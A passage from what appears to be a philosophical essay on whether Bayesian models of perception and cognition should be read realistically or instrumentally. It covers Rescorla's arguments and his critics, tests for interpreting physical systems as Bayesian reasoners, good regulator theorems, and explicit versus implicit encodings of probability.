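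The model also explains why people overshoot more when experimenters degrade the *optic flow*, the streaming of the visual scene past a moving observer. Less reliable evidence gives the prior more influence, so the underestimate grows. If the ratio fell to 0.7, she would stop after about 14.3 m. The same model explains why people undershoot targets that are relatively far away. Rescorla thinks that unifying findings like these and matching the measurements closely are reasons to believe a Bayesian model.

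Some critics object that Bayesian models explain one mystery by another, because nobody knows where the priors come from. Rescorla accepts that this is a gap, but replies that Darwin's theory of natural selection explained a great deal even though Darwin did not know how heredity worked.

### The argument from altered priors

Rescorla also appeals to the way people's responses change with their surroundings. For example, people judging shape from shading tend to assume that the light comes from above. In 2004 Wendy Adams and colleagues showed that this assumption changes after people encounter stimuli that indicate a different direction of light.

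In 2011 Frederike Petzschner and Stefan Glasauer found a similar effect for distance, in a dead reckoning task in virtual reality. People's estimates drifted towards the average of the distances the experimenters had chosen for the session. Participants received no feedback, except in a few training trials at the start that familiarised them with the equipment.

A Bayesian model predicts both the direction and the size of such a drift. Suppose a person travels 12 m and her sense of distance has an error variance of 1. In one session the distances average 10 m with a variance of 3, and in another they average 14 m with the same variance. Once she has learned each session's distribution, the best estimate gives three quarters of the weight to her impression and one quarter to the session's average. The estimate for the same 12 m is then 11.5 m in the first session and 12.5 m in the second.

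Realists can explain the drift by saying that her prior moved to match the session. Instrumentalists can record that her responses changed, but Rescorla argues that they have no principled explanation of why they changed in this way. If a system merely imitates a Bayesian with one prior, we have no reason to expect it to imitate a Bayesian with a different prior when its surroundings change. He calls this the *argument from altered priors*.

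### Could something simulate the change as well?

Ned Block, one of Rescorla's main opponents, replied in 2018 that whatever simulates the effect of a prior "might also be able to simulate the effect of change of priors".

Rescorla concedes that this is possible, but his argument is an inference to the best explanation. To defeat it, a critic must produce another explanation that is at least as good, not just observe that one might be found. The obvious candidate is learning from rewards, which can train a system to imitate one prior and then retrain it to imitate another, but Petzschner and Glasauer's participants had almost no feedback to learn from.

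Other candidates need no feedback. Suppose the traveller always gives her latest impression a weight of three quarters and the average of her earlier ones a weight of one quarter. After enough trips she will also say 11.5 m in the first session and 12.5 m in the second, even though she has no prior.

Changing the spread of the distances can distinguish the traveller with the fixed habit from a Bayesian. If the distances in the second session still average 14 m but have a variance of only 1, the correct weight on the average rises to one half and the best estimate is 13 m. She still says 12.5 m. An experiment that changes only the average distance therefore gives weaker support to realism than one that also changes the spread.

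A device that uses Tweedie's formula also passes this test. It keeps a record of past impressions, which in this session have a variance of 2, and corrects the latest one from 12 m to 13 m without receiving feedback or calculating a posterior. It is unclear whether this device competes with Rescorla's explanation or is an instance of it. He allows the brain to encode the probabilities of possible distances implicitly, without listing each one. He could therefore count the record as the prior, while an instrumentalist could say that it is only a record.

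### Pea plants

Block has another argument, based on an experiment that Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh published in 2016. They divided each pea plant's roots between two pots with the same average nutrient level. The level was constant in one pot and variable in the other. When the average was high, the plants grew more roots in the constant pot, and when it was low, they grew more in the variable one.

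The same pattern maximizes expected utility if the benefit of nutrients rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Suppose that 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of nutrients are worth 0, 1, 4, 7 and 8 to the plant. In poor soil, a constant supply of 1 unit is worth 1, but a supply equally likely to be 0 or 2 units is worth 2 on average. In rich soil, a constant supply of 3 units is worth 7, but a supply equally likely to be 2 or 4 units is worth only 6 on average.

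Rescorla quotes Block's conclusion that the plant behaves as if it represented the average level of nutrients and how uncertain that level is. Block thinks we can be pretty sure that the plant represents neither, since it has no nervous system. Natural selection evidently produced the right behaviour without the representations, and Block argues that it may have done the same with human perception. He calls evolution "a pro-instrumentalist mechanism".

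Rescorla agrees about the plant but denies that the case carries over. How often nutrients arrive is a fact about the pots, whereas a credence is a state of the thing that has it. He notes that a machine's outputs could depend on how often a coin lands heads without the machine having any credences. He also points out that Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh offered no Bayesian model of root growth. They proposed no prior or likelihood, made no precise predictions from such a model, and stressed that their results do not suggest that the plants have credences. Rescorla compares explaining root growth by credences to attributing beliefs to Dennett's lectern, because attributing beliefs to the plant adds nothing to an eventual account of its physiology.

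This answer deals with the pea plants, but it also weakens the argument from altered priors. The distances in a session also have an objective distribution, and a drift towards their average is a response to it. By Rescorla's own standard, such a response is not a sign of credences. His argument therefore has to rest on the precision and range of the Bayesian predictions, which the pea plant experiment does not share.

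Block also sees no reason why evolution should prefer a system that simulates Bayesian inference to one that implements it. One reason to prefer implementation would be that storing priors and likelihoods separately saves memory, at least in an animal that meets many combinations of them. In a stable environment with few combinations, a set of fixed habits might use fewer resources. So Block's evolutionary argument does not favour either side by itself.

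### Rival theories of uncertainty

Block's argument relies on the mere possibility of a non-Bayesian mechanism, whereas Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, appeal to existing alternatives to Bayesian theory. Bayesians often argue that because the mind has to cope with uncertainty, Bayesian theory is the way to describe it. Colombo and colleagues reply that there are several other theories of uncertainty. Imprecise probability theory can give a claim a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Ranking theory grades claims by how surprising they would be if true. Quantum probability uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics, in which the order of two questions can affect the answers.

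Some of these theories fit results that conflict with a simple Bayesian model. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, while another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on within either urn, but they would rather bet on red from the first urn than from the second. If they had a single probability for red in the second urn, their indifference between the colours would make it 1/2, the same as in the first urn. Someone who gives red in the second urn a range of probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7, and judges each bet by its worst case, will prefer the first urn whichever colour she bets on.

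Anomalies also occur in perception. When two objects of different sizes weigh the same, people perceive the smaller one as heavier. Some researchers have called this size-weight illusion "anti-Bayesian" because people expect smaller objects to be lighter, and a prior based on that expectation should make the smaller object feel lighter. Colombo and colleagues accept that a Bayesian could explain such results with other priors, likelihoods or cost functions, but they note that researchers often do not know which of these their participants have.

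These cases count against the general claim that the mind is Bayesian, but less against Rescorla's claim, which concerns particular models that explain well. He allows that perception may be close to Bayesian while deliberate decisions are not, or that only some perceptual processes are. He also thinks that bad answers to explicit questions about probability show little, just as failing a logic class does not show that a student never makes deductions. The size-weight illusion is harder to set aside, because it involves the kind of process he thinks Bayesian models describe well.

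Colombo and colleagues also put their case in Bayesian terms. Let h be the probability of a theory before some evidence comes in, and suppose that the theory implies the evidence. Let α be the probability that the same evidence would turn up if the theory were false. The posterior probability of the theory is then

h / (h + α(1−h)).

They argue that h depends on whether the evidence has another explanation. Let a be the probability that it does, and β the probability that our theory is true even so. If there is no other explanation, they assume that the theory must be true. Then

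h = aβ + (1−a).

Suppose we think an alternative is likely (a = 0.8) and doubt that our theory would survive one (β = 0.2). Then h, the theory's initial probability, is 0.36, and if α is 0.8, the evidence raises it only to 0.41. If a is 0.1 instead, with β and α unchanged, the evidence raises the theory's probability from 0.92 to 0.93.

Ten independent results of the same kind should raise the sceptic's credence from 0.36 to 0.84. But Colombo and colleagues doubt that the results are independent, or that the theory strictly implies them without extra assumptions. If the theory gives each result a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, ten results raise the sceptic's credence only to 0.65.

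The argument makes clear that the two sides disagree about the value of a, but it does not establish that value. Colombo and colleagues think that a should be high because developed theories of uncertainty already exist and scientists have neglected them. Rescorla writes that no non-Bayesian model in the literature matches the explanatory power of the best Bayesian models, such as the model of dead reckoning. Both claims could be true, since a general theory of uncertainty is not yet a model of how people judge the distance they have travelled.

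Colombo and colleagues conclude that we should remain agnostic about whether Bayesian models are true. They suspect that much of the Bayesian approach's popularity comes from the tools it can borrow from statistics and machine learning, and from incentives that favour established methods. That is a reason to look harder at the alternatives, though it doesn't show that any of them is better.

### Models as a starting point

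Zednik and Jäkel think the debate has focused on too small a part of the research. In their account, a Bayesian model of behaviour is the first step in a search that works down through Marr's levels. Researchers begin with an ideal observer, adjust it until it fits what people do, and use it to suggest hypotheses about the algorithm and the brain.

They illustrate the first steps with a task in which people see a bar and say whether it belongs to category A or B. The lengths in each category follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, centered on 10 cm for A and 12 cm for B. If the categories are equally common and all mistakes are equally bad, the ideal observer answers "A" below 11 cm and "B" above it. Real people are less consistent near the boundary, and many prefer one answer.

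Suppose someone's boundary is at 11.5 cm. A bar of that length is about 2.7 times as probable under B as under A, so this boundary is optimal if she gives A a prior probability of 0.73. It is equally optimal if she considers the categories equally common but finds mistaking an A for a B 2.7 times as bad as the opposite mistake, perhaps because she is left-handed and finds the left-hand button easier to press. Zednik and Jäkel call such adjustments tweaks and admit that there are no accepted rules for choosing among them. Some researchers measure a natural environment to see whether it justifies the adjusted prior, while others accept the prior as subjective.

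They agree that instrumentalism may be the right attitude to this first stage. They think that predicting behaviour does not explain it, and that even a proof that the behaviour is optimal does not explain why it occurs unless its optimality helped cause it. But they think instrumentalism is too narrow an account of the whole approach, because many Bayesian researchers go on to propose and test algorithms and neural mechanisms.

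On this view, a good fit is a reason to look for a prior in the mind, which is weaker than a reason to believe one is there. The search can also fail. Zednik and Jäkel expect that different researchers may reach conflicting explanations, because the outcome depends on which adjustments they happen to make.

### Two distinctions

Williams and Drayson argue in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science* that philosophers have conflated two questions. The first is what a model describes. A *black-box* model describes only the relation between inputs and outputs, while a *mechanistic* model describes the processes in between. The second is whether we should believe what the model implies about the world or merely use it. Many writers treat black-box models as instrumentalist and mechanistic models as realist, but Williams and Drayson think either kind can be interpreted as realist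 or instrumentalist. The experiment with the ridges illustrates all four combinations.

| | Realist reading | Instrumentalist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | People's estimates follow the weighting formula, and the fact that it gives the least error explains why | The formula is a convenient summary of the estimates |
| Mechanistic model | The brain keeps track of how reliable each sense is and weights the estimates accordingly | It is useful to talk as if the brain did this |

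The top left box looks the oddest, because it is hard to see how a model that omits the causes can explain anything. Williams and Drayson reply that scientists accept such explanations elsewhere. Cicadas do no arithmetic, but biologists explain why some emerge after a prime number of years partly by the fact that a prime cycle rarely coincides with the cycles of other species. A creature with a four-year cycle meets a 12-year cicada every 12 years but a 13-year cicada only every 52.

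Williams and Drayson trace the confusion to three assumptions. Some philosophers hold that only mechanisms explain, which would rule out the explanation of the cicadas. Others assume that a description at Marr's computational level is instrumentalist, but one can leave the algorithm unspecified without doubting that there is one. And some assume that a realist must believe that neurons explicitly encode probabilities. Williams and Drayson point out that a realist can accept implicit representation, and that some philosophers even defend realism about Bayesian models without positing any representations.

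The point improves the vocabulary but does not resolve the argument between Rescorla and his opponents. When Rescorla calls himself a realist, he means that priors and posteriors are states that come between the input and the output, which puts him in the bottom left box. A person can accept the claim in the top left box and still think people are only as-if Bayesian. All four coin machines, for example, compute (h+1)/(n+2), but this does not settle which of them contains a posterior.

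### Metaphor and mechanism

Critics have also accused Bayesian researchers of switching between these readings when it suits them. In *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, Mangalam (2025) argues that people who defend the idea that the brain performs Bayesian inference call it a metaphor when someone questions the mechanism, then return to talking about mechanisms when someone objects that the metaphor is loose. He also lists terms whose meanings shift. A "prior" is officially a belief about a hidden cause, but researchers often fit it to the data afterwards. "Precision" sometimes means how strongly neurons respond and sometimes how confident a person feels.

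Mangalam shares Bowers and Davis's complaint that adjustable priors can fit almost any result, and he prefers approaches that explain adaptive behaviour without probabilities, such as ecological psychology and dynamical systems theory. His criticism is very broad and includes attempts to derive perception, action and learning from a single principle. It has much less force against Ernst and Banks, whose single-sense measurements committed them to a definite prediction that could have been wrong. He acknowledges that theories of the Bayesian brain range from literal claims about neural circuits to descriptions that treat Bayesian inference as a convenience.

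An analysis presented at a conference in 2026 supports part of the complaint about wording. The researchers collected 6,941 sentences that made claims about Bayesian models as explanations, drawn from 211 cognitive science articles. Three language models scored each sentence for how realist and how instrumentalist it was. Differences between articles accounted for only about a third of the variation in scores, and the rest was between sentences in the same article. About 76 per cent of the articles leaned towards instrumentalism overall and 18 per cent towards realism. Articles on perception and movement were more realist than those on higher-level thinking.

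The scores are only as reliable as the language models' judgement, whose agreement with a human expert on an earlier sample ranged from moderate to high. An author who mixes realist and instrumentalist wording is not necessarily confused. They could be a realist about one model and an instrumentalist about another, or could use "as if" for the behaviour and more literal language for a hypothesis about the brain.

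### Which premises matter?

Rescorla could agree with Colombo and Seriès on every result described here and still draw different conclusions, because they disagree about who has the burden of proof. Rescorla thinks we may believe a successful model until someone develops a rival that explains as much, while Colombo and Seriès think we should withhold belief until independent evidence constrains the model's parts. Anyone who rejects the inference from explanatory success to approximate truth will agree with Colombo and Seriès, whatever the data on distance or movement. For those who accept it, the answer depends on how good the rival models are, which can vary by task.

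Experiments can narrow the disagreement. If a non-Bayesian model predicted the overshooting, its increase with poor optic flow and the undershooting of distant targets, Rescorla would lose his main reason for believing in the slow-speed prior. Colombo and Seriès's main demand about behaviour would be met if researchers estimated a prior in one task and used it successfully in several others without refitting it.

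No such result would settle the case of the device that uses Tweedie's formula. Its record of past impressions changes with the environment, influences every estimate and in theory determines the prior, yet the device never calculates with a probability for any distance. Whether its success would support realism depends on what a physical state must be like to count as a prior.

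## When can a physical state be read as a probability?

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, propose a test for whether a physical state can stand for a probability distribution. The state passes if it changes in response to data the way a Bayesian's beliefs would, regardless of what it consists of or whether anyone looking at it would recognise a number.

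### The consistency condition

Their *machine* has a set of states, a set of inputs and an update rule, which determines where it can move from its current state when an input arrives. An observer who wants to interpret the machine adds two things. One is a model, which gives each input s a probability φ(s|H) under each hypothesis H. The other is an *interpretation map*, which assigns to each state y a probability distribution ψ(H|y) over the hypotheses. Together they imply a probability for the next input:

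P(s|y) = Σ φ(s|H) ψ(H|y), summed over the hypotheses.

The interpretation is *consistent* if, whenever input s can take the machine from state y to state y′, every hypothesis satisfies

ψ(H|y) × φ(s|H) = P(s|y) × ψ(H|y′).

If P(s|y) is not zero, dividing both sides by it gives Bayes' rule. This means that updating the old state's distribution on the input must give the new state's distribution.

For the counting machine, the hypotheses are the possible biases, and the map takes h heads in n tosses to Beta(h+1, n−h+1). After seven heads in ten tosses, the density at bias θ is 1320θ⁷(1−θ)³. If the next toss is a head, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by θ, the probability of a head at that bias, and divides it by 8/12, the overall probability of a head. The result is 1980θ⁸(1−θ)³, the density of Beta(9,4), which the map assigns to eight heads in eleven tosses. The same calculation works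 for every record, so the interpretation is consistent.

The machine's states have other consistent interpretations. For example, the map could take h heads in n tosses to Beta(h+5, n−h+5), which amounts to a prior that favours fair coins. Each toss still adds 1 to the correct parameter, but seven heads in ten tosses now means Beta(12,8), with a mean of 0.6 instead of 2/3. Any other prior over the bias would also work, because the prior and the two counts are enough to calculate the posterior.

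### The difference machine

Virgo and colleagues also describe a machine that stores only d, the number of heads minus the number of tails. It adds 1 to d after a head and subtracts 1 after a tail.

Suppose the coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, is either 0.75 or 0.25, with equal prior probabilities. A head is three times as probable under 0.75 as under 0.25, so each head triples the odds on 0.75 and each tail divides them by three. If d is the number of heads minus the number of tails, the odds are 3ᵈ to 1. When d is 2, the odds are 9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.9 that the bias is 0.75. Another head raises the odds to 27 to 1, as Bayes' rule requires.

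If the bias is instead either 0.6 or 0.4, each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5. When d is 2, the odds are 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 0.69. This interpretation is also consistent. Someone who opened the case would find a counter at 2 and nothing that favoured 0.9 over 0.69.

The physical state also leaves the prior open. An observer who starts with odds of 1 to 9 on 0.75 would read d = 2 as even odds. The hypotheses could also be two diseases instead of two coin biases, as long as one test result is three times as probable under one disease and the other result is three times as probable under the other.

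All these interpretations also apply to the counting machine, because its two counts determine d. After seven heads in ten tosses, d is 4, which we can read as a probability of 0.988 that the bias is 0.75 rather than 0.25. The same two counts also stand for the distribution Beta(8,4).

### What the condition excludes

The difference machine cannot represent a uniform prior over all biases. After a head and a tail, d returns to 0, but Bayes' rule has updated the uniform prior from Beta(1,1) to Beta(2,2). The state d = 0 would have to represent both distributions, and a state can represent only one.

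If we set aside coins that always land the same way, the machine allows a prior over a fixed bias only if all the probability is on a single bias or on two that add up to 1, such as 0.75 and 0.25. This is because a head and a tail together must leave the distribution unchanged. They multiply the probability of each bias θ by θ(1−θ), apart from rescaling, so θ(1−θ) must be the same for every bias with nonzero probability.

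Even a very small error also violates the condition. A real counter has a maximum. Suppose this one stays at 10 when another head comes up. With biases of 0.75 and 0.25, the odds at d = 10 are 59,049 to 1, and another head should raise them to 177,147 to 1. But the state doesn't change, so its distribution doesn't either. The resulting error in the probability is only about 0.00001, yet that is enough to make the interpretation inconsistent. For a fixed bias between 0 and 1, the only consistent interpretations left are those in which the machine is always certain of a single value.

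Noise makes a Bayesian reading even harder. Virgo and colleagues show that such a reading depends on which transitions between states are possible, not on how probable they are. If interference could move the counter from any state to any other, whatever the input, then the machine could be in any state after an input. This holds even if such interference happens only once in a billion steps. The posterior would have to match the distribution for every state, so all the states would have the same distribution. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate inference, which real brains and chips would need, but they do not provide them.

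Some interpretations are *trivial*. If there is only one hypothesis, it has a probability of 1 before and after every input, so the condition always holds. Every machine has this interpretation, including a brick if we treat it as a machine with one state. We could also read every state of a washing machine as a 0.3 probability that it rained in Rome on Julius Caesar's tenth birthday. The machine's inputs are not evidence about that rain, so the probability never has to change.

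The condition also does not constrain how the machine responds to inputs that the interpretation treats as impossible. If P(s|y) is zero, both sides of the equation are zero, whatever state the machine moves to. One of Virgo and colleagues' examples has three states, which represent being unsure between two hypotheses, certain of the first, and certain of the second. Each hypothesis allows only one of two inputs. If the machine is certain of one hypothesis and receives the input that hypothesis rules out, it can jump to a random state without violating the condition. They compare this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction, and suggest that a stricter definition could require sensible posteriors even in such cases.

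### Consistent but false

The condition applies only to the machine's updates, not to the source of its inputs. Suppose someone feeds the difference machine tosses of a fair coin, and we still interpret it with biases of 0.75 and 0.25. After 100 tosses, there is a 76 per cent chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least four. If they do, the machine's state represents, on our interpretation, a probability of at least 98.8 per cent for a bias that the coin does not have. Its updates are still correct, given that the interpretation allows only those two biases.

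Virgo and colleagues intend this result, since a system that reasons correctly in one environment may end up in another. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle treats organisms as approximate Bayesian reasoners. As Biehl and Virgo (2022) point out in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, its original versions instead derive the system's model from its actual environment, so the two cannot differ. That would settle what d = 2 means for a machine that receives tosses of real coins, but it would also mean that no machine could have a mistaken model, and a state that could never be mistaken in this way would be an odd sort of belief.

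### Could outputs, history or a designer decide?

A machine's outputs provide evidence beyond its updates. Biehl and Virgo extend the test to machines that act, using a standard decision problem called a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), in which an agent gets only indirect signals about the state of the world and its rewards depend on that state and its actions. A machine counts as solving a POMDP if its states have a consistent interpretation and its output in each state is the best action given the distribution for that state. The hidden states and rewards belong to the interpretation and need not physically exist. In their example, based on a problem Edward Sondik solved in the 1970s, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for a probability, and its output switches at about 0.119.

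Suppose that, whenever asked, the difference machine bets that the coin favours heads if d is 2 or more, and otherwise declines. With biases of 0.75 and 0.25, the odds are 3 to 1 at d = 1 and 9 to 1 at d = 2, so this policy is best if a lost bet costs between three and nine times what a winning bet pays. With biases of 0.6 and 0.4, it is best if a lost bet costs between 1.5 and 2.25 times as much. An observer who may choose the stakes can therefore keep either interpretation, just as one who may choose the losses can vary the prior in Wald's theorem.

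If we know that a lost bet costs five times what a winning bet pays, and assume that nothing else affects the machine's choices, then with equal priors the larger bias must be between 0.69 and 0.83, which rules out the 0.6 interpretation. It would help even more if the machine displayed its probability of heads on the next toss, because at d = 2 that probability is 0.70 with biases of 0.75 and 0.25, but only 0.54 with biases of 0.6 and 0.4. We would still have to decide that the displayed number is a prediction, and even a complete set of predictions can be compatible with more than one choice of hidden variable.

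Virgo and colleagues note in a footnote that a wider context might single out an interpretation, for example if a designer intended it or evolution selected for it. Suppose the factory makes only coins with biases of 0.75 and 0.25, in equal numbers, and an engineer builds the difference machine to sort them. We can then naturally read d = 2 as a probability of 0.9. If the factory later sells the machine to a firm whose coins have biases of 0.6 and 0.4, we can say that the machine is now overconfident.

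The designer's intention does settle which probability the counter reading stands for in this case, but that intention is a fact about the engineer, not the machine. The same reading on a physically identical machine from the other firm would stand for 0.69. This will seem strange to anyone who thinks a belief is an internal state that helps cause behaviour, since the two machines would do exactly the same things for the same physical reasons. An evolved system has no blueprint, so we would also have to work out which features of past environments shaped it.

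### The intentional stance

In what Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, we predict something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. In the *physical stance*, we predict it from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature. Biehl and Virgo assume that we already know the physical dynamics, and ask whether beliefs and goals can fit them without contradiction. Dennett's example of a lectern passes their test trivially, as a machine with one state and one action, although it failed his because attributing beliefs to it gave no new predictions.

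In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider only a system's outward behaviour. They describe the system by its policy, which specifies how it would act after any sequence of inputs. An observer imagines an environment that provides the inputs and sometimes registers a success, which the system may not detect. If no other policy would make at least one success more likely, the observer may interpret the system as believing it is in that environment and aiming to succeed there.

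Every system has at least one such description. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment where any departure from that policy permanently rules out success, so no other policy does as well. McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of no-go theorem, because it undermines the hope of identifying agents by special features of their behaviour. They suspect that it will rarely be useful to explain what a real system does by saying it believes it must do exactly that.

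McGregor and colleagues also find that the attributed beliefs can differ from an ordinary Bayesian posterior. Suppose a robot needs to succeed only once and has a 0.9 chance of succeeding on its first move. If it succeeds, it enters room X, where only action A brings another success. If it fails, it enters room Y, which looks identical but where only action B brings success. An ordinary Bayesian would give X a probability of 0.9. But the robot's next action matters only in Y, so it should always choose B, as if it were certain of being in Y. They prove that, for such goals, one can always update the attributed beliefs by Bayes' rule on the assumption that the system has not yet succeeded.

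Their framework does not rank the permitted attributions. They acknowledge that this omits a crucial part of Dennett's idea, which is that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) accepts that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context. For the difference machine, 0.9 would be valid in one factory and 0.69 in the other.

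### Good regulators

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, which keep something within bounds as a thermostat does. They claimed to prove that the structure of a regulator must match that of the system it controls if the regulator is as successful and as simple as possible. This famous theorem seems to imply that any system that does its job well needs a model.

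The proof covers less than the title, because a successful regulator may be more complicated than it needs to be. The theorem also uses "model" in a weak sense. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Always doing the same thing is a deterministic policy, and they do not consider it meaningful evidence of a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Some writers still accept the conclusion. For example, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) grants that regulators need internal models and counts a thermostat as having one, but denies that this makes the thermostat conscious.

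Control theorists have a related result, the *internal model principle*. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as a simpler system whose states move in step with groups of states of the thing it models. A clock that opens a sluice gate at high tide would be a model of the tides. The paper proves that any controller with such a model can be consistently interpreted as tracking its environment, with sets of possibilities in place of probabilities. However, the controller's beliefs under this interpretation change only with time, not in response to inputs, just as the clock's hands move regardless of the water level.

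In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) drop most of the assumptions by changing what it means to have a model. An observer attributes a belief to each state of the agent. This belief is a set of environmental states that the agent has not ruled out. After each action and sensor reading, the new belief must include every state that the old belief and the evidence still allow, and it may include others, which amounts to forgetting.

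A thermostat controls a heater, with the goal of keeping a room between 19°C and 25°C. The room warms by 1°C a minute while the heater is on and cools by 1°C a minute while it is off. A sensor reports "cold" at 20°C or below, which switches the heater on, and "hot" at 24°C or above, which switches it off. If the heater comes on at 20°C, the room warms to 24°C, cools to 20°C and repeats the cycle. The heater is on at 20 to 23°C and off at 21 to 24°C, so we can treat these ranges as the thermostat's beliefs in its two states. If the heater is on, the room must be at 21 to 24°C a minute later. If the sensor then reports "hot", the only possible temperature is 24°C. The heater switches off and the belief becomes 21 to 24°C, which is correct but less precise than 24°C.

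The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose the system never leaves a certain set of combined agent and environment states once it is inside, and every state in the set meets the goal. The observer interprets each agent state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that occur with it in the set. These beliefs always update consistently and imply that the goal is met. The observer chooses the set. The thermostat would also succeed if it started anywhere from 19 to 24°C with the heater on, or from 20 to 25°C with it off, and that larger set gives vaguer beliefs.

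Under Virgo and colleagues' theorem, every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model, but the model may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has one state and therefore one unchanging belief, that the door and its surroundings are in some state in which the doorstop works. With a thermostat, the observer supplies the model of the room, and the device contributes only its on and off states. The theorem covers these cases as well as a detective whose beliefs change as she eliminates suspects, so it gives us no reason to expect a regulator's internal states to be elaborate.

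### Is belief too cheap?

One might object that attributing beliefs means very little if even a doorstop can have them. Requiring beliefs to vary from state to state would exclude the doorstop and the brick, but not the table machine or a video of the tosses. Both keep the full record, so we can consistently interpret each record as the posterior for any prior we like. The counter that stops at 10 fails the consistency condition because of an error of 0.00001. The consistency condition is therefore too weak to define belief in the ordinary sense, and in its exact form it is also too strict.

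Virgo and colleagues did not offer it as a complete definition. In their 2021 paper, they call a machine together with a chosen interpretation a "reasoner", and they say that the choice is unavoidable. A video alone is therefore not a reasoner, and when we add a map from tosses to posteriors, the map does all the calculating. But the counting machine also needs a map to turn its counts into probabilities, so this reply needs some account of how much of the calculating the map may do.

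*AI Wellbeing* (2025), which asks whether artificial systems can have beliefs, distinguishes two views. *Pure interpretationism* holds that a system has certain beliefs if it can be interpreted as having them. *Supplemented interpretationism* holds that this is enough only if further background conditions are met. Dennett's condition is that talk of beliefs must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. This excludes the video, because knowing how a camera works explains everything the video does. It also excludes the difference machine for anyone who knows that it subtracts tails from heads.

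This makes beliefs harder to attribute, but whether a system has beliefs then seems to depend on what else the observer knows. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) claims more cautiously that the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one. Evidence can be misleading, so someone who opens the machine and finds a simple counter can withdraw the claim that it had a belief without implying that it has lost one.

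The device that uses Tweedie's formula passes the consistency test as easily as the table machine does. If it keeps every past impression, we can map each record to a posterior over the possible distributions of targets. Its estimates are harder to interpret, because with only a few impressions the histogram is bumpy, and the formula can then give a lower estimate for a higher signal. When the noise follows a bell curve, a posterior mean never does this, whatever the prior. So by Biehl and Virgo's standard, if the penalty is the squared error, such a device's estimates cannot be the best ones for any belief about the targets. With more impressions, they come as close to the best ones as we like, but the standard requires exact agreement.

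## How do explicit and implicit encodings of probability differ?

An interpretation map can turn two counts, a long list or a video of the tosses into the same posterior, but it needs far more computation for the video than for the counts. People often mean this difference when they call one encoding explicit and another implicit. They also use the words for other differences, so two researchers can agree about what is inside a system and still disagree about whether its probabilities are explicit.

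### Beta(8,4) in four formats

A device that starts from a uniform prior over a coin's bias and sees seven heads in ten tosses could store its posterior, Beta(8,4), as a list of 101 possible biases with a probability for each. It could also store just the numbers 8 and 4, or a thousand *samples*, which are biases drawn at random from the distribution, such as 0.71, 0.58 and 0.83. A bias is more credible if more samples lie near it, but no sample is itself a credence. The samples have a mean of about 0.667 and a standard deviation of about 0.13, like Beta(8,4).

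A fourth device has no memory that changes from toss to toss. Someone types in the whole record of tosses, and fixed wiring turns it into a prediction of 2/3. The wiring could be a neural network trained on thousands of coins. The prior shaped the wiring during training, but the device doesn't store it separately.

| Format | What the device holds | Probability that the coin favours heads | After one more head |
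|---|---|---|---|
| List | 101 probabilities | Add up the entries above 0.5, which gives 0.88 | Multiply each entry by its bias and rescale |
| Parameters | 8 and 4 | Apply a formula for Beta distributions, which gives 0.887 | Add 1 to the 8 |
| Samples | 1,000 biases | Count the share above 0.5, which is usually within 0.02 of 0.887 | Keep each sample with a probability equal to its bias |
| Fixed wiring | No distribution | Ask for predictions after many longer records and work backwards | Type in the longer record |

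Updating the samples works because a sample of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being kept and a sample of 0.3 only a 30% chance. About 667 of the thousand remain, with a mean close to 9/13. A device that kept updating this way would run out of samples, so it would need a way to draw new ones.

### Three things "explicit" can mean

In one sense, a probability is explicit if a distinct physical symbol encodes it. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, traces this idea to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. The list contains a symbol for the probability that the bias is 0.7. The device with two parameters has symbols for 8 and 4, but none for that probability.

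Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, proposed a different test: information is explicit if the system can retrieve it in constant time, meaning that the time does not grow with the size of the problem. By this test, the two parameters make the mean explicit, since finding it takes one division, 8/12. The list does not, because the device has to add up 101 products, and a list of 10,001 biases would take about a hundred times as long. The parameters also make it explicit that the coin probably favours heads, since 8 is greater than 4. Neither format makes the size of that probability explicit, because adding up entries takes longer for a longer list, and the usual formula for the parameters has more terms when there have been more tosses. The same store can therefore be explicit for one question and implicit for another.

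People also call a system explicitly Bayesian if it executes Bayes' rule, even if it contains no written copy of the rule. Steiner notes that even Fodor and Pylyshyn do not expect every rule to be explicit, because a system that could follow a rule only by consulting another rule about how to apply it would never get started. Lewis Carroll described this regress in his story about Achilles and the tortoise. Some rules therefore have to be built into the hardware, and the list machine executes Bayes' rule in this way. A device could instead read the posterior from a printed table that has "Beta(8,4)" in the row for seven heads in ten tosses. The posterior would then be written down and easy to look up, but the device would not have executed Bayes' rule.

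Psychologists also use "explicit" for knowledge that people can put into words (Kirsh 2009, *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit*). That sense is irrelevant here, because someone may be unable to state the probabilities that her visual system uses even if her brain has a separate symbol for each.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit

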